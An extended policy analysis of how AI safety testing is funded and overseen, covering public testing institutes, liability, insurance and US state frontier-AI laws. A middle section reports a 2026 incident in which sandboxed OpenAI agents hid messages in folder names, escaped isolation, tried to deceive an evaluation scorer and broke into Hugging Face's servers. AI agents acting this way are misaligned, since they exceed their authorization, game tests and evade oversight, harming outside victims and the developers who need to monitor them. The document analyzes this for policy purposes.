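|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 10 | – |
| 4 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| 3 | 33.3 | −3.3 | 30 |
| 2 | 50 | −20 | 30 |
| 1 | 100 | −70 | 30 |

Each developer prefers that the others pay. If four will pay anyway, the fifth gains 30 by staying out and only 10 by joining. But if two stay out, the other three would lose money by paying, so nobody gets the suite.

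This differs from the pacing game, where each developer did better by rushing, whatever its rival did. Here, a developer whose refusal would make the project fail does better to pay, because it gains 5 instead of nothing. But each of the five would prefer to get the suite free while the other four pay, and the project fails if two of them refuse.

A contract that takes effect only if all five developers sign might solve this, since a developer that refused would get nothing. However, the other four would still gain 5 each by going ahead on their own, and a developer that expects them to do so can safely refuse. Real companies also do not know what the tests are worth to each other, so each can argue for a smaller share of the cost by claiming to have little use for them.

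If the provider can exclude developers that don't pay, free riding mostly stops, because a developer that stays out loses benefits worth 30 to save a fee of 20. Public funding is most useful where exclusion is impossible or would leave dangerous models untested.

The general rule is to fund a good when the sum of everyone's benefits exceeds its cost. In symbols, the condition is *B*₁ + *B*₂ + … + *B*ₙ > *C*, where *B*₁ to *B*ₙ are the benefits to each of *n* people or companies and *C* is the cost. "Everyone" includes people who have never dealt with an AI developer. Suppose the suite cost $200 million, gave developers a combined benefit of $150 million, and reduced the expected harm to outsiders by $80 million. Developers would not fund it together, even if they cooperated perfectly, because it would cost more than they gained. A government should still pay for it, because the total benefit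 is $230 million.

The same rule helps decide how large the suite should be. If an extra set of biology tests costs $20 million and is worth $3 million to each of the five developers and $10 million to outsiders, its total benefit is $25 million, so it is worth adding.

The officials who allocate the money have to estimate these benefits, much as an enforcer judging a pacing agreement does. The funder's mistakes usually do less harm, because funding a useless test only wastes money, while wrongly blocking an agreement could lead to the release of a dangerous model. Beren doubts that grant-making agencies are good at judging alignment research, and would spread academic funding across competing approaches. That is sensible if officials know little, though it means paying for some work that leads nowhere.

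### Who pays and who decides

Taxes, levies and membership fees are ways to raise money, and grants and prizes are ways to spend it. The methods chosen affect who can benefit without paying and who influences what gets built.

| Method | Who can free-ride | Who gains influence |
|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Developers, who pay only as ordinary taxpayers, and foreign users of published work | Ministers and legislators |
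| Levy on developers | Developers that are abroad or too small to owe the levy | The body that spends it, and perhaps the largest payers |
| Membership fees | Non-members, if members publish the work | Members, especially those that pay most |
| Grants from voluntary donations | Every company that does not donate | Donors and the people who choose the projects |
| Prizes | Depends on who finances the prize | Whoever defines the winning result |

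In the worked case, a compulsory levy of $20 million on each developer would pay for the suite and leave all five better off. No developer could refuse to pay and rely on the others to fund it. An equal levy would be harsh on a small company with little use for the tests, but basing the levy on revenue would reduce that problem. A levy also makes the overseer's income depend on the companies it oversees, which can weaken its independence.

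Taxation avoids that dependence but lets the developers enjoy benefits worth $150 million largely at other people's expense, so companies unsurprisingly like it. The British trade association techUK asked for more public money for AISI, Britain's testing institute, before this autumn's Budget, and techUK's *Budget Bytes* calls the increase "a welcome win". OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give more money to AISI's American counterpart. These requests may be good advice, since the total benefits could easily exceed the cost, but they also fit the prediction that each company would rather someone else paid.

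Grants give researchers money in advance, so a small university group can take part, and the funder bears the loss if the project fails. With a prize, researchers bear that loss, which discourages those who cannot afford their own computing power. Prizes work best when judges can easily recognise success. A funder could offer a prize for finding a fault that the judges had secretly planted in a model, but it would struggle to write rules for judging explanations of why models deceive people.

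Companies can also contribute in kind. Britain is spending £100 million on an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Credits probably cost a developer less than their face value, especially if it has spare computing capacity. They also encourage the lab to use the donors' models, so its staff may learn less about other developers' models.

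### What public institutes and industry funds provide

AISI has a much larger budget than its American counterpart. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years to maintain its existing work, according to DSIT (2025). In October 2026 the chancellor announced another £120 million, which the Budget confirmed, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The Treasury's announcement does not specify the period the money covers. If the government spread it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI's annual budget would rise to £100 million.

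Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered.

The institute also pays for outside research. Its Alignment Project has awarded £27 million to 60 projects in eight countries, an average of £450,000 each. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports that OpenAI committed about £5.6 million and that Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also supported the Alignment Project. A separate £5 million fund offers up to £200,000 per project for work on problems such as the misuse of AI, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

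The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement, including $10 million for CAISI, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Transformer estimates that Britain's AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, while ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's.

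*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had nevertheless used this money to complete more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that evaluators could see what the models could do. In June, however, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. By November CAISI had no permanent head, and its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. An unpublished evaluation may still help the government and the model's developer, but other developers and the public cannot learn from it.

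A larger budget has support in Washington. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, even as NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole shrink by about 14%. Representative Jay Obernolte has sponsored a bill that would provide $20 million a year. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody yet knew exactly what the centre would require.

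The administration's request shows the influence that comes with tax money. The extra funds would pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological threats, but also for efforts to speed up innovation and promote America's "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". An evaluator with both jobs may hesitate to publish a finding that would embarrass an American developer abroad.

The main industry fund is small. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a pool of more than $10 million, set up in October 2023 by the Forum's four founding members and several philanthropic donors. The fund has made two rounds of grants, and the Forum chose the latest recipients from over 100 proposals. The remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems. The Forum took over the fund after the Meridian Institute, the outside organisation that ran it, announced in June 2025 that the institute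 was closing, so the developers' own association now manages grants for independent research into the safety of models like theirs.

OpenAI contributed about $7.5 million to Britain's Alignment Project, not far short of the roughly $10 million the Forum's fund raised from all its donors. Voluntary giving is low, as one would expect from the worked case, although developers also pay for safety research inside their own companies, and other companies benefit from whatever they publish.

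California's CalCompute has spent even less. A state law signed in September 2025 provides for a public computing cluster and a 14-member consortium to design it. UC CalCompute Coalition's *What the Consortium Does* explains that the consortium cannot form until the Legislature provides money, yet its design for the cluster is due by 1 January 2027. The coalition's *Primary Documents* page listed no appropriation as of May 2026. The federal government is further along with its own scheme to give researchers computing power, the National AI Research Resource. *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run the scheme's new operations centre.

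### Separating specifications, infrastructure and evaluation

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokers fund FINRA, which oversees them under a federal agency's supervision. Under the proposal, developers would submit models for testing up to thirty days before release, voluntarily at first. The AI industry would fund the body, which creates a conflict of interest.

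Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, responded later that month with a plan to accept industry money while limiting what it can influence. Two of them had been chief AI officials, Vinh Nguyen at the National Security Agency and Elham Tabassi at NIST. They would separate three functions:

- **Specifications** define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only neutral money from outside the industry would pay for them.
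- **Infrastructure** is the shared equipment and software that evaluators use. Developers would fund it, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering body that builds AI benchmarks.
- **Evaluation** is the testing itself. Organisations with a record of serving the public interest would do it, for example by pairing the security research institute RAND with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

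In a test of whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, the specification would state how much help is too much. The infrastructure would include the secure computers and the software that questions the model and records its answers. An evaluator would run the test and judge the result. A developer that paid for the computers would have no say over how much help was acceptable. Results from different evaluators would also be easier to compare if they used the same equipment.

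The separation between funding tests and specifying them is unlikely to be complete, because the testing infrastructure limits what an evaluator can find. If developers paid for software that handled only short conversations, evaluators might miss a danger that appears after an agent has worked on a task for three days. This way, developers could make a test easier to pass without changing its specification. Whoever writes the specifications should therefore be able to reject inadequate infrastructure.

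Finding neutral money is also harder than excluding industry money. CAISI's budget comes from taxpayers, but its stated aims include helping American companies win markets. Philanthropists have views too, and some own shares in AI companies. Nguyen and colleagues are less definite about who should pay the evaluators than about who should write the specifications, so it remains unclear who would cover one of the system's largest costs.

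They also acknowledge that testing is immature. Benchmarks quickly become too easy, results often lack a proper statement of uncertainty, and a certificate for one version of a model may mean little after an update. They would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and have the new body admit that its early findings are provisional. This would avoid false confidence, but a cautious developer would gain less from its efforts.

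### Where funding falls short

A funder that builds a safety test also needs access to models to run it on. Nguyen and colleagues note that developers now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. They propose multiyear agreements that cover both funding and access, including access to models that a company uses only internally, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either one. This would help only with developers that sign, and those with something to hide have the most reason to refuse. An oversight body would need the power to demand access from developers that refuse.

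The same problem appeared in an earlier proposal for a much larger shared effort. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered an international AI Safety Project, comparable to the physics laboratory CERN, that would give leading researchers computing power and advanced models. They warned that the project might not get adequate access to models. They also thought that drawing safety researchers away from the developers might not be worthwhile.

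That second warning applies to smaller programmes as well. Few people can test frontier models competently, and training more takes time. If a government doubles its budget for evaluators next year, much of the money may go on raising salaries or moving people between employers. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that government finds it hard to recruit experts who could easily earn more in private companies. He favours temporary "tours of duty". Nguyen and colleagues suggest scholarships in return for public service, and conflict-of-interest rules to keep evaluation from becoming a stepping stone to a job with a developer. Scholarships increase the number of evaluators rather than just their pay, but the first graduates would arrive years later.

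Some safety work also makes models more capable, which complicates funding decisions. A method that makes an agent follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents, but it also makes the agent easier to sell. Developers would probably pay for much of this work themselves, so a public grant may just replace their spending. If the work also speeds up dangerous development, the funder should subtract that harm from the benefit. Suppose a project costs $100 million and is worth $150 million to developers, but adds $60 million to the expected harm to outsiders. The benefit minus the harm is $90 million, which is less than the cost, so the public should not fund the project even though developers value it at more than it costs.

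Finally, a test does little good if nobody acts on the result. Transformer points out that no company or federal official has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. The centre seems to have tested an Anthropic model a few days before the administration's export controls took it offline, but the results apparently had little influence on the decision. AISI has no direct regulatory power either, but it works closely with other parts of the British government, and developers include its findings in their own reports. Voluntary testing can evidently have some influence, especially when the results are public. But publishing a detailed account of a vulnerability could help an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues would publish general ratings, give developers the confidential findings and classify the most sensitive details.

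A test's value depends on how likely someone is to act on its findings. Suppose the $100 million suite has a one in five chance of revealing a danger that would otherwise do $1 billion of harm to outsiders. If developers always fixed what the suite found, the expected benefit to outsiders would be $200 million. If they did so only a quarter of the time, it would be $50 million. Leaving aside any benefit to developers, the suite is worth its price only if they fix what it finds at least half the time, and a body that can only fund tests cannot make them do so.

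## Harms that the two tasks do not reach

A developer that ignores the result of a publicly funded test has not colluded with anyone. A two-task body can do nothing more about it. The argument for keeping an overseer's powers that narrow has four premises:

1. Overseers lack the knowledge to judge a technology that changes quickly.
2. Wide powers attract capture, because companies gain more from influencing an overseer that can help or hurt them.
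3. A single authority's mistakes spread to every company that has to obey it.
4. Courts, liability, insurance and private bargaining can deal with the harms that remain.

Premises 1 to 3 show only that wider powers have drawbacks. A clumsy and partly captured regulator might still be worth having if nothing else could stop a careless developer from causing a catastrophe, so the argument depends heavily on premise 4.

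### Ignorance and shared mistakes

The claim about knowledge goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek. Krier restates it in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, arguing that a planner in a capital city cannot know the details of time and place that people on the spot know, and that people reveal much of this knowledge only through their choices. A city planner, for example, does not know why a family prefers one street to another.

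Rules written in ignorance can also take up experts' time. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a set of invented stories, includes one about a safety researcher who suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities. Her manager makes her work on a minor fault in face recognition instead, because an outdated rule blocks the release until she fixes the fault. The story should be believable to people who have had to do pointless compliance work.

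Still, Hayek's argument fits AI less well than housing. Millions of households each know a little about what they want, and prices bring that knowledge together. If anyone knows how dangerous an unreleased model is, it is probably a few people at one company, and the price of a subscription reflects almost nothing of what they know. An inspector could learn some of it by asking them. Hayek's objection would then be that the inspector might not understand the answer, or that the answer might be out of date in three months.

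The claim about shared mistakes is weaker if one failure is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose five developers choose their own safeguards, and each has an independent 10% chance of choosing a bad one. The chance that at least one chooses badly is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If an authority with the same error rate picks one safeguard for all five, the chance of a bad choice is 10%, although a bad choice would affect every developer.

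The expected number of bad safeguards is 0.5 whether developers share one safeguard or choose their own. When each failure does limited damage, it is better to let developers differ, since they can copy whatever works. When a single failure could do irreversible harm, a common safeguard is safer. An authority can get some of both advantages by setting a minimum and letting developers add to it.

### Bargaining between AI agents

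Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. His essay is the most developed version of the idea that private bargaining could replace much regulation. It starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining took little effort or money, a polluter and its neighbour could make a private deal that suited both. Bargaining usually takes a lot of both, because people have to find each other, agree on terms and enforce the result.

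Krier expects personal AI agents to do this work for very little. If you had a child with asthma, your agent could announce a high price for driving a diesel lorry down your street. The lorry's agent would either pay you and your neighbours or choose another route. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name a joint price.

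One resident might hold out for an absurd sum. To discourage this, Krier suggests that each resident privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and that software combine the answers into a single offer. Krier leaves it to existing law and democratic politics to decide whether residents start with a right to clean air or the factory starts with a right to pollute.

He also gives the state a substantial role as "framework guarantor". The state would define property rights, enforce contracts and run the criminal courts. It would also prohibit actions that create catastrophic risks, such as a man-made pandemic, because nobody can put a price on those risks and a terrorist with a pathogen does not want to bargain. He opposes both merging the AI developers into a government monopoly and abolishing the state.

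This is compatible with a two-task body only if the police and the courts can enforce the prohibitions without help from an AI overseer. They may be able to when someone deliberately plans an attack, but it is harder when a developer creates a catastrophic risk by accident, because somebody has to recognise the danger before it does harm. Krier thinks AI could help the state protect people more effectively, but he does not explain how officials would identify such a developer.

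Bargaining also requires the parties to know that they have something to bargain about. In early July 2026, Hugging Face had no way of knowing that OpenAI's tests put its servers at risk, so it could not have demanded that OpenAI pay for that risk.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was training and testing new models in sandboxes, which are isolated computers meant to keep AI agents away from the internet and, usually, from each other. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents could still install software through Artifactory, a package server inside the company. On 12 May, an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note on this server asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to make the server contact the internet for them.

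OpenAI missed several warning signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out. In late May, one of its teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. The agents' heavy traffic crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered the break-in, rebuilt the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling that response did not know that the message board existed or realise how much the communication between agents mattered.

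ExploitGym gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the most that its models could do. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and some of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that on 8 July an agent with an impossible task then started a new message board by hiding messages in folder names. About 1,200 agents eventually used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

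Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated to get its flag. They spent days trying to deceive this scorer, although OpenAI's version of the test did not include one and they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

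This search led some of them to Hugging Face. On 10 July, an agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose its files, and in the afternoon another agent got a server to run its commands. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running commands in one place to having administrator access across several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

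About 700 agents took part. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks most were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. In their recorded reasoning, agents often acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Such concerns rarely changed what the agents did, though METR found one that refused to join in because the activity was malicious.

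A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the breach to its own agents until 20 July, after another alarm led its staff to stolen credentials, some of which Hugging Face had already replaced. By then, agents had also taken control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

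OpenAI had made no agreement with another developer, so an anti-collusion enforcer would have had nothing to investigate. A public funder might have made the attack slightly less likely by paying someone to remove the impossible tasks from ExploitGym, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from the 198 that no model had solved. But agents had started leaving notes on Artifactory in May, while training on unrelated tasks. A better benchmark would not have repaired the server or led the on-call staff to stop the test in June. A shared incident database probably would not have done so either, since OpenAI already had warnings from its own systems.

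Whether an inspector would have prevented the attack is less clear. An inspector visiting in June would have had to see danger in activity that OpenAI's responders had examined and allowed to continue. A simple rule might have worked better. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. An official could require such a rule without understanding the model well, but a body limited to the two tasks would have no authority to do so.

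Supporters of the two-task limit can reasonably reply that self-interest and the threat of a lawsuit may be enough for accidents of this size. OpenAI's agents attacked OpenAI as well, so the company had its own reasons to prevent a repetition. It delayed training runs and locked away the model that had done most of the damage. Hugging Face was an identifiable victim with good evidence, and OpenAI is rich enough to pay compensation.

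### When the harm exceeds what the firm can pay

Liability works less well for larger accidents. A firm worth $100 billion might have a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, which a $5 billion precaution would prevent. The expected harm is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so the precaution is worth twice what it costs. But the firm cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. It does better to take the risk than to spend $5 billion on the precaution.

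More generally, let *p* be the probability of the harm, *H* its size and *W* the value of the firm. Society gains from a precaution that costs less than *p* × *H*, but the firm gains only if the precaution costs less than *p* × *H* or *p* × *W*, whichever is smaller. If the firm can pay for all the harm, the two limits are equal and liability gives it the right incentive. In the example, the harm is ten times the firm's value, so the firm has only a tenth of the incentive it should have.

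The firm would pay for the precaution only if it were worth more than $500 billion. Liability therefore deters a rich company better than a start-up with an equally dangerous model. A rich company could also weaken its incentive by moving its riskiest work to a subsidiary with few assets.

The example assumes that victims can identify the firm and will win in court. If they succeeded only half the time, the firm's expected loss would fall to $500 million. The example also assumes that the firm cares only about money. Its executives might buy the precaution anyway because they do not want to cause a catastrophe, but a less scrupulous rival that skipped it would have $5 billion more to spend on its next model.

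### Insurance, punitive damages and strict liability

In *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends that American law adopt strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, and wider punitive damages to address catastrophic risks that nobody can insure.

Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove that the firm was careless. This could matter in a case like Hugging Face's, where a court applying an ordinary negligence rule would have to decide whether it was reasonable to let the test continue on 27 June. Strict liability makes victims more likely to win, but it does not give the firm more money to pay them. If it raised their chance of winning from 50% to 100%, the firm's expected loss would rise from $500 million to $1 billion, still far less than the cost of the precaution.

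Compulsory insurance deals directly with the shortage of money. If the firm had to insure against the full $1 trillion, a fair premium would be about $10 billion without the precaution and close to nothing with it, so the firm would spend $5 billion on the precaution. But the insurance industry probably could not pay a $1 trillion claim. With a $50 billion policy, the firm and its insurer could pay at most $150 billion, and the firm's expected cost without the precaution would be only $1.5 billion. The policy would have to cover more than $400 billion to change the firm's decision.

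Insurers also know little about the danger, because they usually base premiums on past losses and there is no record of trillion-dollar AI disasters. LawAI acknowledges that they would need new methods to quantify the risks. To charge careless developers more than careful ones, they would also have to examine models and safeguards, much as a public inspector would. If a developer cannot release a model without insurance, the insurers in effect decide who gets a licence, and a public body still has to stop any developer that releases a model without insurance.

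Punitive damages could make the firm pay before a catastrophe. Suppose the firm also has a 10% chance of a near miss, a smaller accident with the same cause, which the same precaution would prevent. If a court would award $50 billion after a near miss, the firm's expected loss would rise from $1 billion to $6 billion, and the precaution would become worth buying. The firm could pay this award, so the limit on its assets would matter much less.

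It is hard to set damages for a near miss such as the July attack, which OpenAI called a "warning shot". A court would have to estimate how likely a similar accident was to become a catastrophe, and how bad the catastrophe would be. METR did not study whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because its agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question. A judge or jury is unlikely to understand frontier models better than a specialised regulator, so the objection that officials know too little applies to courts too.

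Large awards would also give developers a reason to hide their near misses. METR acknowledges that, while drafting its report, it knew it might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of its judgement calls, though it stands by its conclusions. METR cannot fine anyone, and developers with $50 billion at stake would be much more tempted to keep outsiders away. Punitive damages for near misses would probably work only if developers had a duty to report them and somebody could check the reports.

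Liability still has an advantage over direct regulation because it lets the firm, which often knows best what will work, choose the precaution. It is a good substitute for an overseer when the harm can be traced to the firm and the firm can pay for it. For the largest harms, the proposed fixes to liability need many of the powers that limiting the overseer to two tasks was supposed to make unnecessary.

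### Collusion between AI agents

The July attack might have fallen within a two-task body's remit if "collusion" included AI agents acting together. The agents' behavior fits the usual definition well. OpenAI had meant them to work independently, but they cooperated for their own purposes and harmed Hugging Face. METR found that one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. The agents also developed conventions for pausing or vetoing each other's actions.

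Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to run an experiment for the group. One promised to disable its own target, tried to postpone, and apparently went ahead after another agent urged it to keep its promise. METR saw little sign of agents relying on others' work without contributing, as the developers did in the earlier example of the shared test suite.

Whether this was an agreement is still debatable. About 95% of the agents were copies of one model, so they may simply have responded in the same way to the same situation. OpenAI trains some of its models to work in teams and believes the unauthorised communication grew out of that training. Competition law is also a poor fit, because it deals with agreements between separate businesses and one company was running all these agents. But an overseer that wanted to protect outsiders would not need to settle whether the agents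 had agreed, since the damage to Hugging Face was the same either way.

The practical problem is getting evidence. Customers can sometimes notice that rivals' prices move together, and a cartel member can confess, as Daimler did. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken into its servers, but it could not see hundreds of agents dividing up the work. To reconstruct how they did, METR needed the message board's 1.2 million entries and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. It had only about 285 transcripts for its first two visits, and it revised its report substantially after OpenAI invited it back and gave it many more.

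OpenAI was free to refuse all of this. It also set the period the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published report. The two organisations agreed on seven questions, six of which closely resembled ones METR had already proposed for such inquiries. The July investigation did not trace misbehaviour to particular training runs or check whether OpenAI's remedies would work. METR believes a full investigation should do both, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

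Even with complete access, an overseer would still need a way to read everything. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. METR found no specific case in which the model had lied but could not rule out that it had. An overseer looking for collusion between agents would therefore have to consider whether its own analysis software might be colluding with them.

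A body responsible for preventing collusion between agents would also need a way to break it up, which usually means stopping the training run or test in which the agents are working. On 27 June that decision rested with OpenAI's on-call staff. The body would need the authority to overrule them, as well as regular access to transcripts inside every large developer. It could then inspect developers and stop their work, even if its official task were still only to prevent collusion. Supporters of the two-task limit can avoid this by applying "collusion" only to companies, but an attack like the one in July would then be outside the body's remit.

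## Requiring information and inspecting developers

To check a developer's claims, an overseer can require published safety plans and incident reports, require periodic outside audits, or keep its own staff in continuing contact with the company. An audit can reveal more than a published plan, and continuing contact can reveal more than an audit, but both cost more and intrude further on the company. American states have so far relied mainly on plans and reports.

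### Safety plans and incident reports

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier AI. Each covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts most of its duties on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
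| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

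SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what safeguards it then applies, and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. Every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.

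The other two states copied most of this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers release the same models everywhere. But each developer largely writes its own standard, so a company that promises little in its framework has little to violate. New York tries to limit this by requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, according to the text from the New York State Senate. California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic.

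SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but it is unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report the attack. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the attack would have counted as a "critical safety incident" only if the agents had used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents did hide messages in folder names, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. OpenAI's lawyers could still have argued that the attack did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

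Any report would also have come after the damage. OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents on 20 July, so California's deadline would have been 4 August. If New York's 72-hour limit had applied from the same date, the report would have been due on 23 July, ten days after Hugging Face shut the agents out. Incident reports can help an overseer prevent a similar accident at another company, but they are a poor way to stop one in progress.

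The penalties are small for large developers, since a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but none of the three laws penalizes those that fail to. These developers may be the start-ups that liability deters least.

New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to operate unless they file a statement of their owners and contacts and pay a share of the overseer's costs. This is registration rather than licensing, because the state does not decide whether the developer's models are safe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

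### Why a developer might report

Such fines add little to a developer's other reasons for reporting. Suppose a developer discovers an incident that no outsider knows about. Announcing it would cost the developer $50 million in lost business. Hiding it would cost nothing unless the truth came out, in which case the developer would lose $150 million in business and pay a $1 million fine. Announcing is the better choice only if the chance of exposure is above 50/151, or about 33.1%. Without the fine, the threshold would be 50/150, or about 33.3%.

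If the developer can report confidentially, so that extra scrutiny and the risk of a leak cost it only $5 million, the threshold falls to 5/151, or about 3%. In this example, confidentiality does far more than the fine to encourage honest reporting.

All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, but a confidential report puts no public pressure on the developer to change. The states will publish anonymous annual summaries, beginning with California in January 2027, though there are so few large developers that it will be hard to say much about an incident without revealing whose it was.

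A higher chance of exposure also encourages reporting. California and Illinois protect employees who work on the most serious risks if they disclose a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. New York's final law dropped the whistleblower protection and outside audits that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

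### Annual audits

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must employ or hire people who understand the safety of frontier models.

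The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may forbid notes or copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has departed from the rules, and how good its internal controls are.

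The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days and send one to the state, but the law gives officials no right to demand the unredacted report. The attorney general, who decides whether to sue, may therefore know less than an auditor the developer chose and paid.

The audit also checks compliance rather than safety. Suppose a framework says that a model needs extra safeguards if it fails a certain biology test. The auditor can check whether the developer ran the test and added the safeguards if the model failed. But the developer could pass the audit with a test that misses most of the danger. An annual audit can also miss problems that develop quickly. An audit of OpenAI in April, for example, would have been too early to find any sign of the July attack.

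The federal government has asked for audits without requiring them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee this work. The president called the approach "self-policing", according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

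Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither creates a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. Two companies could therefore both keep their promises even if one's audit was much weaker than the other's. The accord says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

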